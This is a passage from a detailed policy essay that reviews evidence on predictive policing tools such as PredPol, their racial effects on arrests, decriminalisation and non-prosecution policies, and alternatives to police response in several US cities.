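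The argument holds only if extra patrols produce diminishing returns, some patrols still visit Southside, and officers do not make up the shortfall by looking harder or recording more minor offences. These conditions are plausible for burglary, because a district has a limited number of burglaries each week and patrols may prevent some of them. They are much less plausible for speeding or drug possession, which are so common that an officer with spare time can nearly always find another case.

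The software's design also matters, because PredPol ranks places and directs officers to those at the top of the list. If Southside never reaches the top, patrols won't discover crime there that could show Northside is ranked too high.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the first large field trials, which tested whether an algorithm could forecast crime better than police analysts and whether patrols based on its forecasts reduced crime. The trials involved three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol.

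Every day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes, each 150 metres across, for each shift. In Kent, the researchers sent no patrols and only compared the two sets of forecasts with the crimes that followed, so the Kent results don't cover stops or arrests. In Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day whether officers received the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. They visited the boxes in spare time between calls and were free to decide what to do there.

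The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst did. In the Kent division of Maidstone, 9.8% of the targeted crimes happened inside the algorithm's boxes, compared with 6.8% inside the analyst's. In Southwest Los Angeles, on days when officers didn't have the map being evaluated, the figures were 4.7% for the algorithm and 2.1% for the analyst.

The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues compared the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars with the time officers spent in the boxes over 510 days in Los Angeles. On days when officers used the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. Officers in each division averaged roughly 600 minutes a day in those boxes, so the researchers estimated a fall of 4.3 crimes a week, or 7.4% of the 58 expected without the patrols.

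The 7.4% is an estimated reduction compared with no patrols in the boxes. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime programmes, wrongly describes it as a reduction compared with analyst-led patrols. The equivalent figure for the analysts' maps was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

Directly comparing the days supports the same conclusion. In Foothill, officers used each kind of map for 62 days, and there were 346 targeted crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were about 8.7 and 8.9, respectively.

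The random draw also decided only which map officers used, not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers have more time for the boxes on quiet days, when they answer fewer calls, so quiet days rather than the patrols may explain some of the link between patrol time and lower crime.

The trial did show that the algorithm changed which residents saw the police. In Southwest, on average, 97% of the algorithm's boxes appeared in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. The analyst's boxes moved much more, with 27% repeated the next day and 3% after 30 days. People living in one of the algorithm's boxes could therefore expect officers to keep coming back, even if the division as a whole had no more police than before.

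### Arrests in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrest records from the Los Angeles trial to test whether the algorithm changed the racial mix of people arrested. The algorithm made no clear difference across whole divisions. In Southwest, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on days when analysts made the predictions and 67% on days when the algorithm did. The figures were 12% and 11% in Foothill, and 15% on both kinds of day in North Hollywood.

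Total arrests in the divisions didn't change significantly either, although they fell slightly in Southwest. Inside the boxes, arrests almost doubled.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in the algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
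| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for the fact that officers had the algorithm's map on fewer days. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that arrests rose because the algorithm had found places with more crime. Extra patrol time doesn't explain much of the increase, since officers spent only about 12% longer in the algorithm's boxes.

In Southwest, police arrested 158 Black people in the algorithm's boxes, compared with 71 in the analysts' boxes over the same number of days. They arrested slightly fewer Black people across the whole division, so the algorithm seems to have concentrated arrests in particular places rather than added to the total.

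The racial mix of arrests inside the boxes is less certain than the figures for whole divisions. Black people's share of arrests rose from 70% to 76% in Southwest's boxes, and from two of 33 arrests to nine of 61 in Foothill's. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

Dividing arrests by crimes is a fair adjustment if officers were arresting people for the crimes in the boxes. The researchers didn't separate arrests by offence, so some of the extra arrests could have been for drug possession or old warrants, which more burglaries in an area would not explain.

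The crime counts also look wrong, or at least need explaining. Brantingham and colleagues count 1,937 crimes in the algorithm's boxes in Southwest, but Mohler and colleagues counted only 38 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars in those boxes while officers were using the map. These offences make up about 55% of reported crime in the city, so the total for all types should be around 70. The larger number may include crimes from other days.

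Both counts suggest that the algorithm's boxes in Southwest had almost twice as much crime as the analysts' boxes, so the comparison between the maps probably holds there. The comparison is less reliable in Foothill, where the algorithm's boxes had about three times as much crime by the larger count but only twice as much by the smaller one. The apparent fall in Foothill's arrest rate may therefore result from how the researchers counted crimes.

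The study didn't measure stops or searches, and arrests make up only about 1.6% of the roughly 1.5 million contacts that Los Angeles police have with the public each year. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that stops rose without arrests also rising. But officers could have stopped many more people in the boxes and found nothing, which would have seriously harmed those people.

The study also couldn't show whether arrests were fair, because the racial shares would match if officers were equally biased with both maps. The results suggest that the algorithm didn't clearly make arrests more unequal than analysts did when it used data on burglary and vehicle crime. Brantingham and colleagues warn that this may not hold for software that uses arrests or offences where officers have more discretion.

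### What happened when predictions stopped reaching officers

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023, first circulated in 2021) compares predicted places that officers were told to patrol with similar places they weren't. It covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where police used PredPol to choose 24 boxes in each district for every shift.

On 20 November 2019 the police added home and commercial burglary to the offences PredPol used to choose its daytime boxes. The original list included assault, robbery, car crime and calls about gunfire. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the old list but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare the old-style boxes that officers received before the change with those they didn't receive afterwards. Some old-style boxes also appeared on the new maps, and the analysis accounted for this overlap, each place's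 past crime and district-wide changes over time.

Serious violent and property crime fell by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 box-shifts (one box during one day shift), about 30% of the average of 9.3 in predicted boxes. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring boxes, because it also fell when the eight surrounding boxes were included. Traffic incidents rose by 0.8 per 1,000 box-shifts, compared with an average of 1.7, but the evidence was weak.

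The effect on arrests differed by race. The table shows how many arrests Jabri expected if officers did not receive the boxes and the estimated change when they did, both per 1,000 box-shifts. The p-value is the chance of seeing a racial difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Type of arrest | White people: expected, change | Black people: expected, change | P-value for the difference |
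|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence, inside the box | 0.41, −0.34 | 0.99, −0.08 | 0.085 |
| Serious violence, including surrounding boxes | 0.94, −0.64 | 1.95, +0.47 | 0.019 |
| Serious property crime | 0.55, −0.55 | 1.27, −0.89 | 0.639 |

For serious violence, the gap widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. The estimated rise in arrests of Black people across the wider area could be due to chance. The change in property crime arrests did not clearly differ by race.

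Traffic arrests are a stronger reason for concern. They appeared to rise for Black people, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people. The difference between Black and white people was statistically significant (p = 0.047). Officers have wide discretion over traffic stops, so this is consistent with the worry that they use spare time in a box to enforce minor offences against some drivers more than others. But the study counted traffic incidents and arrests, not every stop, so it can't show how many drivers officers pulled over and let go.

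These estimates are fragile because arrests were rare. In the property-crime row, the model implies that sending out the boxes eliminated every expected arrest of a white person, which is hard to believe as an exact figure. Jabri also had no data on where officers went, so the study measures the effect of giving officers the boxes, many of which they may have ignored.

The results do help to test Salib's counter-argument. Serious crime fell where officers received the boxes, so a model using those crimes would gradually select those places less often. But calls about gunfire rose by an estimated 0.6 per 1,000 box-shifts. Residents may have been more willing to call when police were near, or officers may have heard shots and reported them. Either way, more police led to more records of an offence that PredPol was using to decide where to send police. The estimated increase was larger than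 the average number of calls in predicted boxes, about 0.5, so its exact size is doubtful.

### Why the two arrest studies can both be right

The Los Angeles researchers compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared patrolling predicted places with leaving similar places unmarked on the map. A city could get different answers from these comparisons, one reassuring and one worrying.

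Suppose directed patrols lead to four extra arrests in any high-crime box, three of Black people and one of a white person. If an algorithm and an analyst both choose high-crime boxes, 75% of the extra arrests will be of Black people under either map. The Los Angeles method, which compares the two maps, would show no racial difference. Jabri's method would show the extra arrests, because it compares boxes with and without directed patrols. Those arrests would count as disproportionate if Black people had made up less than 75% of arrests in the box before the patrols.

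Other differences between the studies could also explain their results. They took place in different cities and years, and the Los Angeles software used only burglary and vehicle crime data. Brantingham and colleagues combined all types of arrest, which could hide a change in traffic enforcement. Jabri examined several types separately, which made it more likely that at least one difference appeared by chance.

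A police chief who has already decided to send officers to hot spots can learn more from the Los Angeles study, which gives little reason to think that an analyst would produce fairer arrests than this kind of algorithm. Jabri's study is more useful to a city council deciding whether to have directed patrols at all, because it shows a possible trade-off between preventing serious crime and treating drivers equally. The council could try to keep the benefit by telling officers not to make minor traffic stops during these patrols, but neither study tested that.

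### Where PredPol's predictions fell

In 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published the broadest analysis of PredPol's predictions. Its journalists worked with the news site Gizmodo, which had found the predictions on an unsecured server. They compared 5.9 million predictions, made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 American cities and counties, with census data on race and income.

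The analysis used block groups, which are census areas of about 600 to 3,000 people. In at least 32 of the 38 places, the most heavily targeted 5% of block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. These block groups had a higher proportion of white residents in at least eight places, and of low-income households in at least 27.

The pattern was common but usually not strong. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the typical correlation between predictions and the share of residents who were Black was 0.16, and for low-income households it was 0.27. These figures may understate the problem, because a block group is much larger than one of PredPol's boxes. The journalists examined 46 mostly white block groups whose populations had changed little, and in 36 of them the predictions clustered on blocks with more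 Black or Latino residents.

The Markup also obtained arrest records from 11 agencies. In all 11, police made more arrests per resident in the areas PredPol targeted most than in the jurisdiction as a whole. But arrest rates in predicted places were about the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. The records therefore show that the software pointed to places where police were already active, but not that it caused more arrests there.

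Only two agencies provided any records of how officers responded to PredPol's predictions. One supplied just two days of data. Records from the other, Plainfield in New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of predictions. If those records are complete, PredPol could hardly have changed arrests in Plainfield, however skewed its maps were.

PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that some areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. This is plausible for burglary, and the journalists couldn't rule it out because they had no independent measure of crime. It doesn't explain predictions of drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. PredPol said it advised customers against forecasting them, but Piscataway in New Jersey received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. Police there arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the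 rate of white people. Piscataway was therefore using the software in the way most likely to create a feedback loop.

Some predictions also had little connection with the arrests police made. At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol forecast an assault 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there, four for assault or domestic violence and most of the rest for drug possession or outstanding warrants. The company said the police had set up too many shifts, which produced duplicate predictions. But if officers did follow the forecasts, residents would have faced frequent patrols meant to prevent violence that led mostly to arrests for other reasons.

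PredPol's founders had evidence of unequal patrolling before this investigation. In a 2018 study of Indianapolis, according to The Markup, a team led by one of them estimated that the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company didn't adopt it, and its chief executive said the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

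In that answer, the company treats patrols as protection, while critics treat them as a burden, and the Los Angeles and Jabri studies suggest they can be both. The company's argument would be stronger if police forces recorded what officers did during these patrols, because for a resident, seeing a parked police car is very different from being searched.

### Border Patrol and the roadside stop

PredPol only directs officers to locations. Newer systems can single out individual drivers, which affects stops much more directly. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that US Border Patrol was using number-plate cameras and an algorithm to identify suspicious journeys based on drivers' origins, destinations and routes. Agents could then ask local police to stop a car. The financial monitoring that 404 Media described in 2026 works similarly.

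This reporting shows that the practice exists. It doesn't measure how often algorithms prompt stops, how many of those stops find evidence of a crime, or whether they affect one racial group more than others. Reporters are more likely to hear from drivers who complain or sue, and police are more likely to publicise stops that uncover drugs or cash, so neither group of cases is a fair sample.

The hit rate matters because a system that sounds accurate can still flag mostly people who aren't smuggling. Suppose a system checks a million drivers, 100 of whom are smuggling. It correctly flags 90 of the smugglers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. If police stopped everyone it flagged, more than 99% of the stops would involve people who weren't smuggling. The real programmes may do better or worse than this, but nobody can tell unless Border Patrol publishes its flags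 and their results.

Ordinary stop records may not show the algorithm's role. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed police to stop a driver for a genuine traffic offence even if they want to investigate something else. An officer who receives a tip can wait for the driver to speed or forget to signal, then record only the traffic offence. The driver may never learn why the officer was watching, and a researcher would count the stop as routine traffic enforcement. Police forces could identify these stops by asking on the stop form whether an algorithm or a tip from another agency prompted the stop.

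## What the tools leave alone: poverty and the criminal law

Critics of police data tools argue that the main causes of criminalisation are the law and poverty, which no police model can change. Even a detailed stop form doesn't show why driving on a suspended licence is a crime, or why the driver couldn't pay the fine that led to the suspension. Green fears that even fair and accurate tools can make those causes harder to tackle. The evidence largely supports the critics on minor offences, but less so on serious violence, because extra police prevent some of it.

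It is hard to say which cause of arrests is the main one, because the causes multiply. The number of arrests for an offence is roughly the number of times people commit it, multiplied by the chance that police notice and the chance that an officer who notices makes an arrest. Suppose people in a town possess cannabis on 20,000 occasions a year, police notice 5% of them, and officers make an arrest half the time. That gives 500 arrests. A forecast that moves patrols elsewhere might halve the chance of noticing, leaving 250. Legalising cannabis would leave none. So would an order to give warnings instead, but a new police chief could withdraw it. There is no sensible way to divide the original 500 between the law and patrols, so it is more useful to ask what each change would do and how long it would last.

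### How law and poverty lead to arrests

A shoplifter who takes $200 worth of goods risks arrest, while an employer who underpays a worker by $200 will probably never face the police. Under US federal law, Labor Department investigators mostly treat unpaid wages as money to recover. A deliberate breach can be a crime, but a court can imprison the employer only after an earlier conviction. *Employers Steal Billions from Workers' Paychecks Each Year* (Cooper and Kroeger, 2017) estimated that employers in the ten most populous states underpaid workers by $8 billion a year through minimum-wage violations alone.

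There are reasons to treat theft and underpayment of wages differently. A theft can turn violent, and an underpaid worker may want the money more than a prosecution. But predictive policing builds in this difference because it starts from the crimes that police record. A burglary model has no data on unpaid wages, and police on patrol wouldn't find them. A labour department could build its own model to choose which employers to inspect, but lawmakers would still decide whether employers who underpay have to pay money or go to prison.

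Poverty makes contact with the police more likely. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) lists trespassing, petty theft and driving without a valid licence, registration or insurance among the common minor charges in the United States. Someone who can't afford car insurance may drive without it, and someone without a home may trespass by sheltering in an empty building.

Poverty also makes the same penalty harsher. A $250 fine takes 25 hours to earn at $10 an hour and five hours at $50. Higgins (2022), in *Boston Progressives Fear Rollback of Reforms After DA's Early Exit*, quotes the head of a charity that was still paying bail of $1, $25 and $100 for people in the Boston area who couldn't get out of jail without it. *Abolition by Algorithm* reviews research showing that someone who loses a job after a few days in jail may end up with high-interest loans and an eviction.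 Some American prisoners also receive bills for "room and board", and further fines if they don't pay.

Poverty affects what people do as well as how police treat them. Hunt (2022), in *The Limits of Reallocative and Algorithmic Policing*, cites research in which better work opportunities reduced crime but not drug use. If that research is right, some of the extra arrests in poor areas reflect extra crime, and critics who blame all of them on enforcement overstate their case. The finding still supports the structural argument, because policing algorithms don't improve work opportunities.

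### The year of birth and the risk of arrest

Arrest records reflect both what people did and what police chose to act on, and both change over time. *The Birth Lottery of History* (Neil and Sampson, 2021) followed more than 1,000 people who grew up in Chicago, using arrest records from 1995 to 2018. People born in the mid-1980s were roughly twice as likely to be arrested in young adulthood as those born about ten years later. Differences in family background and early childhood did not account for the gap.

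The study shows that a person's record depends heavily on when they grew up. It doesn't show that policing alone made the difference, because crime also fell and young people's behaviour changed over those years. Drug arrests are the clearest sign of changing enforcement, since police have so much discretion over them.

In *Cohort Bias in Predictive Risk Assessments of Future Criminal Justice System Involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin, Neil and Sampson built models on the older Chicagoans to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. When they applied the models to the younger group, the predictions were consistently too high for every racial group and every type of model they used. A young person could therefore get a high risk score partly because police had arrested so many people born a decade earlier.

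Retraining a model on newer records would help, but only after a delay. To learn how often people are arrested by the age of 24, researchers have to wait until a group reaches that age, and by then the next group may be growing up under different laws and police priorities. A bias audit that only compares racial groups could miss the problem, because the scores may be too high for everyone.

### More police, fewer murders and more minor arrests

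Research on police numbers provides the strongest evidence against a purely structural account. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, studied 242 large American cities between 1981 and 2018. A simple comparison would mislead, because a city may hire officers when it expects more crime, and official counts of officers contain errors. The researchers therefore used two methods, one based on the timing of federal grants for hiring police and the other on a second, separate count of officers to correct errors in the first.

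Both methods supported the estimate Salib cites, that every 10 to 17 extra officers prevent about one homicide a year. Saving a life therefore cost roughly $1.3 million to $2.2 million, while American cost-benefit studies often value a life at more than $7 million. Relative to population, the fall in homicides was twice as large for Black people as for white people. These gains required no change in the criminal law or in poverty.

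But larger police forces also made more arrests for "quality-of-life" offences such as disorderly conduct, loitering and drug possession, and these fell disproportionately on Black people. Arrests for the most serious crimes went down. The number of minor arrests therefore depends partly on how many officers are available to make them, and a model trained on those arrests could predict more disorder simply because a force had hired more officers.

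The balance was worst in cities with relatively large Black populations, where extra officers prevented fewer homicides, and perhaps none among Black residents. Minor arrests rose most in these cities, and arrests for serious crimes did not fall as they did elsewhere. Chalfin and colleagues infer that officers protect people by being present rather than by making more arrests. This is plausible, although these cities differ from others in many ways besides how officers use their time. Their inference suggests that a city could keep its patrols and tell officers to make far fewer minor arrests.

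In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, Huq (2019) argues that the usual mathematical definitions of fairness miss what matters most, and would judge an algorithm by the net burden it places on a racial minority and its long-term effect on racial inequality. The same test can apply to hiring police or repealing a law. By this standard, more police may help Black residents of an average large city, but the case for hiring them is much weaker in the cities where Black residents get the extra arrests without a clear fall in homicides.

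### Not prosecuting minor offences in Boston

Prosecutors can reduce the harm of minor arrests by dropping the cases, which requires no prediction. Agan and colleagues tested the effect in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. The prosecutor on duty in a courtroom there handles whatever cases come up that day, and some prosecutors drop many more than others, so similar defendants got different decisions largely by luck.

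The study covers non-violent misdemeanours (less serious crimes) between 2004 and 2018. Its main results apply to defendants whose cases a lenient prosecutor would drop and a strict one would pursue, about 10% of the sample. Dropping the case reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years from about 55% to 26%. The number of new complaints fell by 60%.

The benefit went mostly to people with no criminal record, whose chance of a new complaint fell by 81%. For people who already had a record, the results were unclear and may point to an increase. This pattern suggests that the record itself causes much of the harm. In Massachusetts, a charge enters the state's criminal records once a clerk reads it out in court, and some employers can see it even if the person is never convicted. The effect appeared within three months, and neither long cases nor convictions seemed to explain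 it.

A new complaint depends on the police as well as the defendant, so the effect might only reflect officers being harsher towards people with records. But it was larger for offences where officers have less discretion, which suggests that defendants' behaviour changed too. A more serious weakness is that the prosecutor's name was missing from the files in 67% of otherwise suitable cases. The researchers got similar results in courts and years with fewer gaps, so the missing names probably don't explain the findings.

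A second test came from a change of policy when Rachael Rollins became district attorney in January 2019. She had promised not to prosecute most cases of certain minor offences, including theft under $250, low-level drug offences and breaking into vacant property. The share of non-violent misdemeanour cases that prosecutors dropped rose by six percentage points, from 36%. The share of all non-violent misdemeanour defendants who faced a new complaint within a year fell by three points, from 26%.

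If the six-point rise caused all of that fall, about half of the people it spared prosecution would otherwise have faced a new complaint within a year. The researchers' estimate was 59%. Yet only 30% of prosecuted defendants did. The people spared may have been unusually likely to reoffend, but probably either the estimate is too high or Rollins's arrival also changed other things.

The policy might also have encouraged other people to commit crimes, if they no longer feared prosecution. Police data up to February 2020 show no increase in the relevant types of crime, and reports of theft, fraud and property damage fell. These figures are noisy, and shop owners may not bother to report a theft that they expect prosecutors to drop. The figures therefore don't rule out a small rise in crime, though they show no sign of a large one.

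The policy left the listed offenses in law. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Suffolk County District Attorney Declines to Prosecute Low Level Offenses*, prosecutors could still pursue a listed charge with a supervisor's permission. Higgins reports that prosecutors dropped more low-level cases than before but still pursued many, and that local campaigners set up a court-watching group to check whether Rollins was keeping the promise.

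Rollins left in January 2022 to become the federal prosecutor for Massachusetts. Within weeks Kevin Hayden, the new district attorney, declined to commit to any list, and his spokesman said that each case should be decided on its own circumstances. Rollins ran for district attorney again in 2026 and finished third in the September primary with 22.7% of the vote. Hayden won with 50.8% and had no opponent in November (Miller (2026), in *Hayden holds back challengers to win DA nomination*). Rollins had resigned from the federal post in 2023 after an ethics investigation, so the result was not simply a judgment on the list.

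Hayden campaigned on historically low crime, so crime in Boston has been low both with and without a public list. It may now be difficult to learn more. Eledroos and Constantino (2026) complain in *How can voters know if Suffolk DA Hayden deserves a second term?* that Hayden has sidelined the office's data and research work. Constantino analysed data for Rollins and left soon after Hayden arrived, so he is not a neutral witness. But published figures are as necessary for judging a non-prosecution policy as they are for judging an algorithm.

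### New York after mass street stops

New York City gave up most of its street stops. Stops were already falling in 2012 under pressure from lawsuits and protests. In August 2013 a federal judge ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the police had been stopping people unconstitutionally, and stops kept falling under a new mayor. The table shows what happened, using the police department's own figures, with the number of stops rounded.

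| Year | Recorded stops | Murders |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 686,000 | 515 |
| 2013 | 192,000 | 335 |
| 2015 | 23,000 | 352 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 319 |
| 2021 | 9,000 | 488 |

In New York, stops fell by about 97% between 2011 and 2015, and murders fell by about a third. Murders rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, but stops had already been rare for years, and murders also rose nationwide. Without a similar city that kept its mass stops, nobody can say exactly what New York's murder rate would have been if they had continued there. Still, if hundreds of thousands of stops a year had been holding murders down, murders should have risen soon after the stops fell.

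MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) help to explain why it didn't in *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests in New York City*, a study of the extra officers New York sent to high-crime areas. Violent felonies there fell by 11% and burglaries by 46%, according to *Abolition by Algorithm*. But most of the extra stops were based on vague suspicion, and MacDonald and colleagues found that these had no measurable effect on crime. Only stops based on stronger evidence, amounting to probable cause, were associated with a reduction. Like the national research on police numbers, this suggests that officers can prevent crime by being present, without stopping large numbers of people.

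The court's involvement has lasted longer than Boston's list. In 2026, a monitor still audits the stops and finds many unlawful frisks and searches. But recorded stops have been rising again, to about 25,000 in 2024. The ruling limits the grounds for stops but does not cap their number.

### Sending someone other than the police

Some calls don't need a police officer. From 1989, a programme called CAHOOTS in Eugene, Oregon, sent a medic and a crisis worker to people in distress. Salib doubts that such services could replace much policing. CAHOOTS answered 17% of the city's emergency calls, but three-quarters of those were for welfare checks, transport or other non-emergency help. Fewer than 2% involved a reported crime, which was always trespass.

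These figures show that CAHOOTS didn't take over the most dangerous police work. Its work could still have mattered, because whether a welfare check ends in an arrest can depend on who responds. Testing that would require comparing similar calls handled with and without police, which a list of call types doesn't allow.

Evidence from Denver comes closer to that comparison. In June 2020 the city began sending a mental health clinician and a paramedic to certain calls in some of its police precincts. Dee and Pyne (2022), in *A Community Response Approach to Mental Health and Substance Abuse Crises Reduced Crime*, compared those precincts with the rest of the city. Reports of the minor offences the programme targeted, such as trespassing and public disorder, fell by 34%, with no detectable change in violent crime. Part of the fall may come from record-keeping, because a paramedic who finds someone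 trespassing doesn't write a crime report. That person still benefits by avoiding a criminal record.

Denver later extended its service across the city, but these programmes can be fragile. The clinic that ran CAHOOTS ended the service in Eugene in April 2025, after more than 35 years, because it was short of money.

Other alternatives have weaker support. One that Salib reviews is violence interruption, in which local workers try to talk people out of shootings. Even in the most favourable study he cites, it had no measurable effect on crime at nearly half of the sites. A programme can be less harsh than policing and still be ineffective, so a city should test it as carefully as it would test a forecast.

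### Counting prisoners or counting arrests

Salib objects that decriminalisation would free few people. Only 3.8% of people in American state prisons are there mainly for possessing drugs, and another 6.2% for vice, decency and similar offences. Violent crimes account for 58.2%, serious property crimes for 15.3%, and drug trafficking and similar offences for 10.2%. He also cites Ben Grunwald, who examined several ways of cutting imprisonment by 25%, 50% or 75% and found that all would increase crime.

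This is a strong argument about prisons, but it has little bearing on arrests, because a count of prisoners on any one day consists mostly of people serving long sentences. Even if 800 of a county's 1,000 criminal cases a year were minor, most of the people in that count could still be serving long sentences.

| | Cases a year | People locked up | Average stay | Locked up on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
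| Minor offences | 800 | 24 | One month | 2 |
| Serious offences | 200 | 100 | Four years | 400 |

Legalising all the minor offences would free only two of the county's 402 prisoners, but it would prevent 800 of the 1,000 cases and the records that result from them.

Agan and colleagues report that Americans face about 13 million misdemeanour charges a year, which make up more than 80% of criminal cases. In their Boston sample, courts sentenced only 3.3% of prosecuted defendants to incarceration. Salib's percentages also leave out local jails, where people usually serve short sentences or wait for trial.

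Arrest figures show a similar pattern. The FBI estimated that American police made about 10.1 million arrests in 2019. Drug possession accounted for about 13% of them, more than three times its share of state prisoners. Murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault together made up about 5%.

Salib is still partly right, because legalising drug possession would leave almost nine in ten arrests in place. A city also wouldn't want to abandon every minor charge. Drink-driving, which is usually a misdemeanour, accounted for about another 10% of arrests, and some domestic assaults are misdemeanours. Large reductions would require lawmakers to review many offences one at a time, and they would disagree about some.

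No national database records the reason for every street or traffic stop, so nobody can calculate the share that decriminalisation would remove. It could be small, because speeding, the most common reason for a traffic stop, is often a civil offence already. Making an offence civil prevents an arrest and a criminal record, but an officer can still pull the driver over. To reduce stops, a city would have to forbid officers from making them for particular offences, or use cameras, as Salib proposes.

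### What people need while poverty lasts

The best argument for working on policing now is that poor people suffer most from crime. Serious crime can also make people poor. Research Salib cites found that victims earn less afterwards, rely more on public benefits and have worse health. Salib points out that ending racism, joblessness, homelessness and addiction is "a very long-term project". If a city waited for better schools and jobs to reduce violence, its poorest residents would suffer most in the meantime.

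Structural reforms can also go wrong. Some American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records early in the hiring process. *Abolition by Algorithm* cites research suggesting that this backfired, because employers who couldn't see a record discriminated against groups they thought likely to have one. Cities also don't always keep promises to move money out of policing. New York and San Francisco pledged in 2020 to cut their police budgets by about 17% and 14%, but neither made the deep cuts it had promised.

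Hunt, a philosopher and former FBI agent, compares "reallocative" policing, which moves money and duties from police to other services, with "algorithmic" policing, which hands some of an officer's decisions to software. Some supporters of reallocation would take it as far as abolition. Both approaches respond to the kind of policing Hunt saw as a new agent, when a detective took him out looking for gang members to question and told him, "I'm going to get you into a fight tonight."

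Hunt supports moving some tasks, such as mental health crises, to people with the right training. He rejects abolition for three reasons. It isn't clear which agencies count as police, since FBI agents and detectives do much of the same work as patrol officers. The United States has more guns than people, and someone has to respond quickly to violence. Some people would harm others even in a fair society, so that society would still need an institution with powers similar to those of the police. He adds that if the police disappeared, only rich residents could afford private guards.

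Hunt's argument is stronger against immediate abolition than against a long-term plan to need fewer police. Many abolitionists would build up other services first. His examples, such as a sexual assault on a remote road, show that someone must answer emergency calls, but not how many officers a city needs or whether they should arrest people for trespassing.

Hunt thinks police officers have to weigh crime reduction against equality, dignity and the limits of their authority, and to give reasons for using force. He objects to algorithmic policing, even when the data are unbiased, because software that replaces this judgement respects neither the officer nor the people being policed. He quotes a Los Angeles officer who said that colleagues using PredPol needed to learn only "what the map means and how to use the map".

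Hunt accepts that an officer can follow a map and still use good judgement on arrival, so his complaint applies more to how departments train officers and use software than to forecasting itself. It is also less persuasive against a rule that only forbids stops an officer would struggle to justify. Such a rule takes away some of the officer's discretion, but it protects people from being stopped on weak grounds.

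He concludes that either approach is acceptable only if it respects everyone as a person, and he favours community policing that treats people fairly and explains its decisions. This condition is too general to settle most disputes, since both supporters and opponents of Boston's list said they were treating defendants as human beings. It is more useful for choosing what to do with a prediction. Salib mentions research showing that machine learning can predict who is likely to be shot accurately enough to help prevent shootings. A city could use that prediction to send a police officer to the person's door, as Chicago did with its list, or to offer them a job and a safer place to live.

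## Are the tools used as their designers intended?

People decide how to use a prediction, so a reform built on a data tool can miss its aim if they ignore the tool, follow it only when it suits them, or use it for something else. The reform can also fall short if the tool's designers give it a goal too modest to matter. These problems need different remedies. Orders and inspections could get police to use a tool they had been ignoring, but would do more damage if police were using it for a harmful purpose.

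The best evidence on how far people act on a tool's output comes from a police programme in Chicago and from courts in Kentucky and Virginia. The courts are useful because both states said they wanted to lock up fewer people, and researchers could measure whether they did.

### Twelve extra seconds in Chicago

Murders in Chicago rose by 58% in 2016. In February 2017, the police opened Strategic Decision Support Centers in two of the most violent districts, the 7th (Englewood) and the 11th (Garfield Park). Four more districts followed about six weeks later. Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022) report in *Policing and Management* that the department already had detailed crime data and thousands of cameras, but few officers outside headquarters used them. One commander said officers were "just patrolling randomly".

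Each centre combined several changes:

- sensors that detect gunshots, easier camera controls and new phones for officers
- HunchLab, software that forecasts where violent crime will happen
- a civilian analyst who studied crime in the district
- a daily briefing, at which the commander set tasks and reviewed the previous day's.

In one case, the Englewood analyst found that thieves had taken 18 cars from a neighbouring district and left them all near the same junction. The commander sent extra patrols, and officers arrested a man with a long history of car theft and a connection to an unsolved quadruple murder. The districts received no extra officers, and the start-up costs were less than 3% of each district's budget.

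Kapustin and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the centres by combining data from other parts of the city.

| Area | Period in 2017 | Estimated change in shooting victims |
|---|---|---|
| Englewood | February | −62% |
| 11th district | February | −55% |
| All six districts | February | −32% |
| All six districts | February to March | −25% |
| All six districts | February to April | −21% |

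By six months the estimated effect had shrunk, and it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The fall of 62% is for one district in one month. It amounts to 13 fewer victims per 100,000 residents, or about four people in a district that the researchers put at around 30,000. The estimates for Englewood and the 11th district narrowly missed a lenient threshold for statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Shootings had risen unusually fast in these districts in 2016, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal, although the researchers chose their comparisons to guard against this.

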